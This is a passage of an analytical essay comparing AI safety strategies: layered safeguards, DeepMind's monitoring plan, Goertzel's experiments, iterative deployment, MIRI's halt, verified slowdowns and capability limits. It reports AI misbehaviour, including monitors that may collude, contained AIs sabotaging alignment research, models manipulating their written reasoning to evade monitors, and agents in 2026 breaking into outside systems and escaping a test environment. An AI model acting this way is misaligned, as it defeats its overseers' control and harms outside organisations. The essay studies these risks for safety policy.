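If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and have no shared weakness, all three will fail together only one time in a thousand. With a 5 per cent chance of a shared weakness, the risk rises to about 5.1 per cent, and adding more layers can't bring it below 5 per cent. Gwern was right that another layer can't make matters worse, as long as it doesn't weaken the others or make people bolder. Layers can't fix a shared weakness, as his opponent correctly said, but that objection needed such a weakness to be almost certain, and his opponent offered little reason to believe this beyond the AI's intelligence.

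Safety layers are less reliable against a hostile AI than sprinklers are against a fire, because the AI would look for the one route that avoids every layer. Layers also fail together when they depend on the same thing. For example, two monitors built from the same model will tend to miss the same tricks. Gwern himself thought the institute should spend little on layers unless it started building an AGI, since academics and companies were already working on computer security.

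### Google DeepMind's plan

Google DeepMind now works roughly along the lines Legg proposed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Legg co-wrote, describes how the company hopes to build AGI without severely harming humanity. The AGI they have in mind would match or beat 99 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they think it plausible that powerful AI systems will arrive by 2030. Shah and colleagues accept that some approaches to safety could give stronger theoretical guarantees, but think it unclear whether these will "be ready in time". Other approaches are more makeshift and will be ready sooner, "but with rough edges".

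They apply Legg's argument from the deadline when choosing research projects, mostly picking approaches that will be ready sooner. They call their aim an "anytime" approach, meaning the company could quickly put the safeguards in place if necessary, so they concentrate on measures that fit easily into the way companies already train AI.

The plan has two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that pursues the goals its makers intend. Once a model is more capable than its overseers, they need help to judge its work, so they might have two copies of it show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. If one copy slips in a subtle error, the other should expose it. Developers then train the model on these judgements and search for situations in which it still behaves badly. This is an attempt to find a technique that Yudkowsky said he wasn't counting on. In the 2013 conversation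 that Open Philanthropy published, he said he knew of no technique for turning a powerful AI "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly one.

The second line of defence is there in case the first has failed. The company treats the model like an untrusted employee and restricts what it can access. A monitor that needs little compute checks everything the model does and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable one.

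Shah and colleagues discuss how such layers might fail together. The monitors may themselves be misaligned AIs that choose not to report what they see, so any safety argument that relies on monitoring has to allow for collusion. For safeguards against misuse, Shah and colleagues also recommend that separate teams design and attack them, because colleagues may share blind spots. These precautions reduce *c* in the formula, which may do more good than adding another layer.

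The plan differs most from Friendly AI theory in postponing problems close to those Yudkowsky started with. These include AIs that edit their own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), goals that drift as an AI learns, and superintelligence. Shah and colleagues leave them for later because they assume that AI capabilities won't make large sudden jumps if computing power and research effort grow gradually. Builders can then test their safeguards on each generation of AI and correct mistaken assumptions before the next one.

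For superintelligence, they hope that each generation of aligned AI will align the next better than people could. This requires the first line of defence, because an AI that is merely contained might sabotage the research or not try very hard. Errors could also compound with each handover, though there would be far fewer handovers than the billion rewrites that worried Yudkowsky.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. Shah and colleagues use the example to show that people can't wait to observe the most severe harms before acting. A defender of the theory-first position could reply that the physicists didn't settle for imperfect safeguards, but the physicists had a well-developed science to calculate with. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to understand a model well enough to certify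 that it produces only safe outputs, without checking every input. Shah and colleagues think researchers are far from being able to do this. They support longer-term research on formal methods and on agent foundations, which grew out of the early work on Friendly AI, but as a bet alongside the main plan.

They also share the best-effort position's main premise, writing that if an incautious developer races ahead, restraint by others "may not accomplish very much". However, they conclude that developers need common standards, and they consider governance at least as important as the technical work. Legg told Axios that AGI "can and should be regulated" (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025). Someone can therefore want the first AGI to be as safe as possible without wanting to win a race to build it.

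The company's safety work has since moved closer to its products. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the 2025 paper is still the best guide to the safety team's overall vision. The team used to favour conceptual approaches that it thought could scale to superintelligence, and avoided the immediate priorities of Gemini, Google's main AI model. It now helps to align current Gemini models, partly because one of their near successors might itself drive AI research.

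This work also shows how much can depend on one layer. Shah and Farquhar rely heavily on reading the reasoning that today's models often write out in ordinary language before they answer. They are preparing for models whose reasoning nobody can read, and for those models they expect to fall back on the second line of defence. They think tests that could catch a deceptive model would be hugely important but look intractable to develop.

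Shah, who according to 80,000 Hours leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that company safety teams are probably the biggest technical force for making AI systems safe. If so, Legg was right that safety researchers would have most influence by working on the systems likely to come first. But that doesn't show that their methods are good enough. Reed (2026) interviewed the founder of Resolution, a new non-profit that pursues neglected safety research, about the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. The founder thought the plans could work but that nobody had a strong argument that they would, which falls short of what Nesov asked for in 2008.

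## The case for building early systems and learning from them

Ben Goertzel thought it was too early to demand a strong argument that AGI would be safe, because the knowledge needed for such an argument could only come from experiments on early systems. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think very hard about safety. Goertzel kept building, and his later project was OpenCog.

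In October 2010 he published an essay called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The scary idea was that an AGI is almost certain to kill everyone unless its builders have a rigorous theory of Friendliness. Goertzel couldn't find a written argument for this, so he reconstructed one from what people around the institute had told him. The economist Robin Hanson quoted its four premises in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. In plainer words, they are:

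1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AGI that started with roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff will very probably end badly for humans unless it starts from an AGI with a provably friendly design.

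Goertzel accepted that these premises would support the scary idea. He found the claim about random minds plausible but doubted the rest. Human values seemed fairly robust to him, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He was unsure how a hard takeoff would end, because he thought the outcome depended on features of the AGI that researchers had not yet identified.

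Goertzel also thought the claim about random minds was irrelevant. Anna Salamon of the institute used it in a 2010 guest lecture for a course that Goertzel taught with his father. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel recounts answering that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it carefully and bring it into society. By his account, Salamon then argued only that the risk was above zero and the stakes were very high.

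Goertzel found this retreat irritating, but the weaker claim can still justify a lot of caution. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a hard takeoff and, if one happens, a 50 per cent chance that an AGI without a proof turns out badly. The risk of disaster from this route is then 15 per cent, which is well short of "almost certain" but much higher than the risk anyone would accept of an aeroplane crashing. Goertzel gave good reasons to think the institute was overconfident, but he didn't show that the risk was small.

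Goertzel's reply about random minds also depends on how people build AGI. He expected a system with explicitly written goals, and he conceded in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) that controlling an AGI's goals might be harder if its builders copied the human brain without understanding it well. Today's leading systems are not copies of brains, but their builders have the same difficulty. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed". But training on human writing doesn't pick a mind at random, so neither side's 2010 picture of AGI fits today's systems very well.

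### Could anyone prove that an AGI is safe?

Goertzel doubted that anyone could produce the proof Yudkowsky wanted. A proof about a program concerns an ideal mathematical computer, but an AGI would run on a physical one. Applying the proof to a real machine requires assumptions about its hardware and the laws of physics, and physicists have revised those laws before. Yudkowsky asked only for a proof that assumes the chips work properly. That seems reasonable for ordinary software, but it is less reassuring for a superintelligence, which might discover physics its designers didn't know.

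Goertzel had a more serious objection to the goal itself. Even if a theorem showed that an AGI would always pursue some goal G, somebody would still have to write down G, and he thought "safe" and "friendly" were too vague to turn into mathematics. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition avoids a list of human values, but it would also need an exact definition.

Goertzel had a design, GOLEM (goal-oriented learning meta-architecture), that he thought might lead to a provably safe AGI. It puts a fixed outer program around an AI that can change. One component scores possible futures by how well they meet the original goal. Another searches for new versions of the program that controls the AI's actions, and a predictor estimates which futures each version would bring about. A tester checks the predictor against records of the past. The outer program then installs the version that is predicted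 to serve the goal best. This lets the AI become much more intelligent while the standard for judging each new version stays the same.

Goertzel's argument for GOLEM was informal, and he thought the design needed far too much computation to be practical. He told Muehlhauser in 2012 that it might never be feasible to build. Even so, he considered it greater progress towards Friendly AI than anything the institute had published.

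He suspected that any AGI running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. But unpredictable behaviour can still stay within provable limits. Nobody can foresee every move of a strong chess program, yet a programmer can prove that it will never make an illegal one. The proof is possible because the rules of chess are exact, so the lack of an exact goal seems a bigger obstacle than unpredictability.

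Hanson was sceptical for another reason. He doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. If it could, he thought its creators had only a remote chance of constraining it with a provably friendly design, and an even smaller chance that the design would come from a small, secretive team. Goertzel and Pitt also thought a guarantee of friendliness unlikely in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), but they saw a middle course between throttling AGI development and proceeding recklessly.

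### Experiments first, then a theory

In the 2010 essay, Goertzel proposed starting with systems such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video-game characters and robot servants. Researchers would study the systems' ethical behaviour as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AGI, pause, or build a guardian system he called an "AGI Nanny". Goertzel and Yudkowsky both wanted a theory before anyone took the most dangerous step, but Goertzel didn't think researchers could find it without early AGIs to study.

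In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel asks what would happen if someone deleted the explicit statement of an AI's goal. He thinks most current systems would lose the goal, while a system that truly possessed it would rebuild it from its memories and habits. He proposes copying an AI into a sandbox, damaging the copy's goal in controlled ways, and measuring how far and how fast the goal recovers. Researchers would use some kinds of damage to fit the theory and others to test its predictions.

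The mathematics is relevant to Yudkowsky's worry that small errors could add up over a billion rewrites. Suppose each rewrite moves an AI at most one unit further from its goal, and a repair then halves the total distance. The AI will never be more than two units away, however many rewrites follow. If each repair removes only half a unit, the distance can grow without limit, even though each step looks harmless.

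This question is more useful than whether values survive self-improvement in general, because researchers can try to measure the two rates. But Goertzel had not yet run the experiment when he wrote about it. A successful experiment would show only that a goal lasts, and a bad goal that grows back after people delete it would be more dangerous than one that doesn't.

Goertzel also had a moral reason for not waiting, which was that people suffer and die every day from things that a benevolent AGI might prevent. Critics replied that hurrying for a good cause does not make the resulting mistakes less harmful. The argument also assumes that the AGI will turn out well, because building it sooner would save nobody if it killed everyone. And it counts somewhat against Goertzel's own plan, because experiments, a theory and a collective decision would all take time.

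### Would the lessons carry over?

The plan depends on early systems staying weak enough to study safely. Some readers on LessWrong objected that toddlers are a poor example, since they grow into adults. Others pointed out that a child learns without redesigning its own brain, whereas a hard takeoff would require an AI to redesign itself. Goertzel could fairly reply that a toddler-level AGI probably wouldn't know how to do that. But researchers learn most about advanced AI from advanced systems, so the most informative experiments are also the ones most likely to escape their control. Goertzel worried more that malicious people would misuse early AGIs or rush to build a superhuman one.

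Even if the early systems stay under control, researchers may learn the wrong lessons from them. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) debated whether rules that constrain a weak AI would also constrain a strong one. Muehlhauser thought a superhuman AGI would realise that it could achieve its goals better by getting around its rules. A weaker system might obey them in every test only because it couldn't find a way around them. This is an example of the context change that worried Yudkowsky.

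Goertzel answered that intelligence and goals are closely linked in practice. He doubted that a superintelligence would devote itself to something as stupid as rearranging all matter into images of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser saw no reason for such a machine to abandon that goal, because doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument, but said the institute had none either. If he was right, though, goals change as intelligence grows, and a weak system's goals may be a poor guide to a strong one's. Experimenters would have to learn how goals change with intelligence, and then assume the pattern holds beyond the range they had tested.

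In the dialogue, Goertzel said he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. Muehlhauser conceded that the scary idea was common at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up his conclusions after working through the arguments.

Goertzel also observed that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This explains well why people who want to wait are at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that they should have to prove their case. A drug company has to provide evidence that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and an AGI could harm many more people who never agreed to the experiment.

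### The guardian system

Goertzel worked out the guardian proposal in 2011. He imagined an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its mission, and help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. People would use this time to decide what future they wanted, and within 200 years the guardian would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

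He argued that halting technological development is impractical, that technology lets smaller groups do ever more damage, and that humans will become less able to monitor it. He thought a guardian would be much easier to build than an AI likely to bring about a good future by itself. He wanted the guardian to be temporary because he opposed permanent limits on technology. The guardian would also end disease while it held back more dangerous developments, which would prevent much of the suffering and death that waiting would otherwise involve.

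According to LessWrong's page on *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that making a guardian safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel replied that a guardian needn't rewrite itself radically, so its builders could avoid the problem of keeping goals stable through endless self-improvement. Muehlhauser expected any advanced AI to want to improve itself, since this would help it achieve its goals.

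Goertzel's reply removes one hard problem but leaves that of specifying the machine's goals, which he had himself raised as an objection to proof. The guardian should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. That is close to asking what people would want if they knew more, and someone would have to specify it well enough for a machine that controls the world. Goertzel called specifying the goals "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". His safeguard was to make the guardian open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood its goals, though he admitted that it might misunderstand this instruction too.

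The politics would be at least as hard. Either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they did, or one group would have to install the guardian without asking everyone else. Goertzel's 2010 plan also looks less flexible if he is right that people can't halt technology, because they may not be able to pause collectively when the experiments are finished.

### How companies defend gradual release

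OpenAI now makes a similar argument for learning from real systems, most fully in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). OpenAI used to imagine AGI as a sudden leap from systems that solve toy problems to one that changes the world. On that view, developers can prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it tries to make each one safe by learning from the last. It calls this iterative deployment and claims that release "aids rather than opposes safety".

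Releasing a system shows how people misuse it and gives society time to adapt. OpenAI's earlier statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that people can work out what they want while the stakes are still fairly low. But the company admits that lessons from earlier models are "not definitive" for later ones. It also expects that some future models may be too risky to release normally. It might restrict those models to trusted users or release only the tools the models invent.

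Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the 2025 document but accused the company of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had cited its cautious handling of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 as an example of the old thinking. Brundage pointed out that the company had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned, which was already iterative deployment. He feared that OpenAI now wanted overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back.

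Goertzel's argument is a stronger case for experiments than for commercial release. Researchers can learn a good deal from a system in a secure laboratory, though not how millions of people will use it. His plan also included a point at which humanity would stop and choose, which iterative deployment lacks unless companies or governments add one.

Some of the lessons have come from incidents that harmed outsiders. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got out of control and broke into several organisations' systems, including government systems and those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the incidents in November as part of the learning process, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of a *New York Times* story. He said the only known way to make the technology safe is through contact with reality. Pachocki found that the agents in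 the Hugging Face incident had respected a rule against manipulating people but had gone beyond their task in other ways, which is useful evidence about how training shapes behaviour.

Pachocki also gives the best evidence that safety research needs advanced systems. He writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to progress in AI itself. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, a method nobody could have tested in 2001 because no models reasoned in writing then.

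But OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. So a safeguard researchers learned from one generation is already weakening in the next, much as Goertzel's critics feared. The experiments haven't produced the theory he hoped for either. Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, and thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He still wants to build an automated AI researcher and work on alignment with it, but he believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

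## The case for slowing everyone down

Pachocki hoped that developers would slow down together, which would push back the deadline instead of leaving each project to plan around it. Yudkowsky was dismissive of this idea in 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he predicted that if anyone persuaded the US Congress to regulate AI, the final rules would be "completely unworkable". He also thought regulation was unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to cope with Friendliness.

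Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called this neglect of politics a "fundamental error". In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that researchers would not get to choose the values of the most dangerous AIs. Those AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, so they would belong to corporations and governments, which would build them to pursue profit or power. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force through regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development, much as governments already restrained the makers of dangerous cars and household chemicals.

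Hibbard was right about the cost of the computers and about who would own them. But he wanted the law to govern what AIs value rather than delay them, which is much harder for a regulator. He himself complained that the institute's guidelines didn't rigorously define words like "valid" and "good". An inspector would need a good part of Friendly AI theory to certify an AI's values, but could enforce a limit on the size of training runs mostly by finding and counting computer chips. This is one reason people who want a slowdown tend to start with the chips.

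In 2012, Muehlhauser asked how difficult it would be to stabilise the world "so we can work on Friendly AI slowly". This was number 19 in a list of strategic questions called *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and he did not answer it. The institute went on working mainly on the theory, though Yudkowsky wondered the following year whether slower economic growth might allow more time for that work.

### How MIRI came to ask for a halt

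In September 2021 Yudkowsky still expected little from delay. He told the mostly anonymous participants in an online discussion that the main difficulty was technical. Even if a handful of careful projects cooperated, he thought somebody else would build an AGI and kill everyone between three months and two years later. When one participant replied that this sounded like a coordination problem on a larger scale, Yudkowsky answered that no remotely plausible amount of coordination would solve it.

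Another participant suggested making the public afraid of AGI research. Yudkowsky asked what the extra months or years would be for if everyone died at the end anyway. He also feared that officials would turn the public's fear into a reason for their own government to build AGI first. But he wanted companies to publish less, because every published advance used up some of the remaining time.

Within two years he was asking for a far larger delay. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made AI a political subject, he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. In January 2024, MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would now prioritise policy and public communication. It wanted the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better.

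Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want international observers to monitor all the hardware that could train more powerful AIs. They suggest making it illegal to keep more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 unmonitored. They would also outlaw publishing research that makes AI more efficient.

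A demand for rigour leads to this position fairly directly. Let *F(t)* be the chance that someone has finished the theory by time *t*, let *D* be the deadline, and let *q* be the chance that a system launched without the theory turns out well. If builders use the theory when they have it and launch without it when they don't, the chance of a good outcome is:

P(good) = F(D) + (1 − F(D)) × q

Moving the deadline back by *d* years adds:

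Gain = (F(D + d) − F(D)) × (1 − q)

Suppose the theory has a 5 per cent chance of being ready by the present deadline and a 35 per cent chance of being ready 20 years later. If *q*, the chance that AGI turns out well without the theory, is close to zero, as Yudkowsky believes, the delay raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 percentage points. If *q* is 40 per cent, the delay raises it by 18 points. So people who trust imperfect safeguards also have a reason to want more time, but Yudkowsky has hardly anything else to hope for, because he thinks that launching first achieves almost nothing and that the theory won't be ready by the present deadline.

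The delay is worth much less if *F* barely rises during it. This could happen if Goertzel and Pachocki are right that safety research needs more advanced AI systems to work on. The formula also leaves out other catastrophes that might happen while people wait.

### A verified slowdown

The most detailed proposal of 2026 would let AI keep advancing during the delay. In July the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario by six authors in which the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. *AI 2040* calls for a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look*. Companies in several countries would approach superintelligence slowly and in the open, and Kokotajlo wants them to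 share "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed a little of the text, explains how the plan would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips. The two governments would order them to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to the other's factories. The governments would find existing chips from sales records and the power consumption of large data centres, then move them to licensed sites that both sides could monitor. Engineers would need another year or two to finish the monitoring equipment.

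Both countries would hold their AIs to the same capability limit and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AIs about as capable as the most brilliant people, and set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. Because the plan doesn't assume that these AIs can be trusted, they would work inside guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people.

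In the best case, Alexander writes, more mathematical systems that people could prove to be aligned would replace today's. The plan would then end with something like the theory Yudkowsky wanted in 2001, except that AIs would have done most of the work. Shah and colleagues worried that an AI which is merely contained might sabotage such research, and the slowdown depends entirely on getting honest research from such AIs. The plan allows several years to find out whether this is possible, more than a company in a race would have.

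*AI 2040* also describes a Plan S, which is much closer to the halt that MIRI wants. In a LessWrong discussion, one of its authors called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". A reader argued that a long halt would give people time to raise human intelligence, and that their wiser successors could then decide what to do about AI. The author thought it almost impossible to raise the intelligence of most of humanity within 30 years. Someone who prefers Plan S therefore needs another use for the time or must be willing to wait for generations.

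### Limits on how capable AI may become

OpenAI's leaders proposed something looser in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Pachocki wanted developers to adopt shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

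*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes Altman and Brockman's two principles for these limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman also wrote, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, finishing Friendly AI theory would not be enough to justify building every AI the theory allowed.

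Perplexity has an exact definition. Developers show a model *N* tokens (words or pieces of words) of text that it has not seen, and record the probability it gave each token before seeing it. Then:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from eight equally likely ones. Lower scores are better, so a limit would forbid companies from going below a certain number. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and actions.

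Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to work on shared measures and wrote that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he thought basing a limit on loss had three drawbacks.

The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that it misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on the general measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

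OpenAI's own figures support him. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noticed that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have let through most of OpenAI's progress in that time. He still thought the measure useful, and pretraining has improved quickly since then. But scores also depend on how a developer splits text into tokens and which data it uses, so an inspector couldn't easily compare two companies' scores.

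Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. They could change their training, at almost no cost, in ways that worsened the score without weakening the model. Or they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AIs that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

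He would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, particularly if a model has learned to hide what it can do. OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to one that didn't.

### Could the parties cheat?

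A government could sign an agreement and keep training in secret. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, so the plan has to work even if somebody hides the other 1.5 per cent. One reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. It would have trouble staying hidden, and monitoring of the best legal AIs would make it hard to use them for its research. Alexander reports that the group estimates such a project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

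That estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient every year, a project with a thirtieth of the computing power would match the old leaders in about three years:

ln 30 / ln 3 ≈ 3.1

If they improved by 40 per cent a year, it would take about ten years. Matching those companies would still leave the project short of superintelligence, but you can see why the plan tries to slow research on algorithms as well as control the chips.

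One LessWrong reader thought it would not slow that research nearly enough. He wanted governments to punish researchers for sharing discoveries, as they already do with some military technology. An author replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety claims. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could then run it in secret.

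Alexander accepts that an agreement of this kind becomes impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI. Counting chips can therefore give researchers probably decades at most to work on the theory. That would still be much more time than they have now.

### A lead for the less careful

If only careful developers slow down, careless ones overtake them. OpenAI gives this as its reason for wanting shared rules. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. A company that wants to stay in front can stop only for as long as its lead lasts.

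An agreement has to include everyone near the front, which in practice means China as well as the American companies. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project thinks China could plausibly agree. China's leaders have some of the same fears about AI, and since they are behind, they would prefer an enforced tie to losing. The United States is ahead, so it has a motive to refuse. The scenario avoids this problem by assuming that American leaders are wise, so it is much better evidence that an agreement could work than that anyone will sign one.

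Axios lists a gridlocked Congress and tension with China among the obstacles to a slowdown. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy, even to people who probably wouldn't listen. According to the AI Futures Project's blog, his colleagues followed up in August with tentative proposals for US-only regulation, and he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Domestic rules would at least bind the companies now in the lead. Voluntary limits are weaker, because companies have already loosened their own safety rules under competitive pressure.

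### Antitrust law

American competition law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among AI companies to hold back better products could easily look like one. Customers could argue in court that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement just by publicly supporting a slowdown.

Good intentions may not be much of a legal defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept public safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

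Companies could try to avoid the problem by acting separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that each developer could adopt "individually". Rivals who behave alike without agreeing to do so don't break the law. But a company that publicly invites its competitors to match its limits gives a plaintiff some evidence of an agreement, and the limits are of little use unless competitors match them.

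Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private pact among developers, but not to the government agreement that MIRI and Kokotajlo want. Congress can order every developer to stop at the same point, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for such a law, even if it would restrict competition.

### Unused computing power

A slowdown could also make later progress more sudden. Suppose a treaty freezes the size of training runs for five years while factories keep doubling the world's stock of AI chips every year. When the treaty ends, developers have 32 times as many chips as when it began. They could make a jump within months that would otherwise have taken five years. Safety research on earlier systems is least useful after this kind of abrupt change.

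Alexander gives the fact that treaties end as a reason to use the time they provide quickly instead of waiting as long as possible. He points out that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

Governments could prevent the build-up by limiting chip production as well as chip use. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion preferred a version of the plan that does this, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years, even if research on algorithms continued. Plan A does nearly the opposite, letting computing power grow while holding back algorithms. Another reader pointed out that this makes a leaked or rediscovered algorithm more dangerous, because there would be so much hardware to run it on.

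Raising the ceiling in small steps would also help. Developers would use much of the new computing power as it arrived, and inspectors could examine each generation before allowing the next. This approach suits Kokotajlo's plan and OpenAI's limits better than it suits a complete halt. If a halt didn't restrict chip production and collapsed before anyone had finished the theory, developers would resume the race with far more computing power than they had when they stopped.

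## When should a careful project stop researching and launch?

Unless an agreement slows everyone down, a careful project has to decide for itself when to launch. Scott Alexander raised this problem with Yudkowsky in 2008, commenting as "Yvain" on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Alexander argued that even if Yudkowsky coded an AI immediately, with an unfinished theory, it would be more likely to be friendly than one from a competitor who had never considered the matter. Yudkowsky therefore had reason to continue his research only as long as he could still win. Alexander asked what the "minimum necessary amount of Friendliness research" was, after which going ahead at full speed would have a better expected result than doing more research. Because Yudkowsky seemed to have no plans to stop until he was completely satisfied, Alexander supposed that he must have a lot of contempt for his competitors.

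In 2012, a LessWrong commenter suggested that if the institute knew what day somebody would switch on an unfriendly AI, it should switch on the best design it had the day before. Otherwise, it should keep working as long as it was more likely to improve its design the next day than somebody else was to launch.

This compares the right two events, but it must also weight the probability of each by how much that event would change the risk. A project might improve its design every day by a trivial amount, while a rival's launch might kill everyone.

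### A rule for launching

Let *r* be the chance that the project's own system would cause a catastrophe if it launched today, and let *R* be the same chance for the rival's system. Let *h* be the rival's launch rate per year, given that nobody has launched yet, so a rival who is on average six months away has an *h* of 2. Assume that the first launch settles humanity's future.

If the project waits for a short time Δt, the rival gets there first with probability *h* × Δt, and the chance of catastrophe then goes from *r* to *R*. The expected cost of waiting is therefore *h*(*R* − *r*) × Δt. In return, the project gets a safer system. Waiting pays as long as:

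fall in *r* per year > *h*(*R* − *r*)

Suppose that research reduces *r* at a constant proportional rate *k*, so that *r* falls by *k* × *r* per year. The project should then launch when *kr* = *h*(*R* − *r*). Solving for *r* gives the risk at which it should stop researching:

*r*\* = *hR* / (*k* + *h*)

Faster research lowers this threshold, because each month of waiting buys more safety. A more reckless rival, or one closer to launching, raises it.

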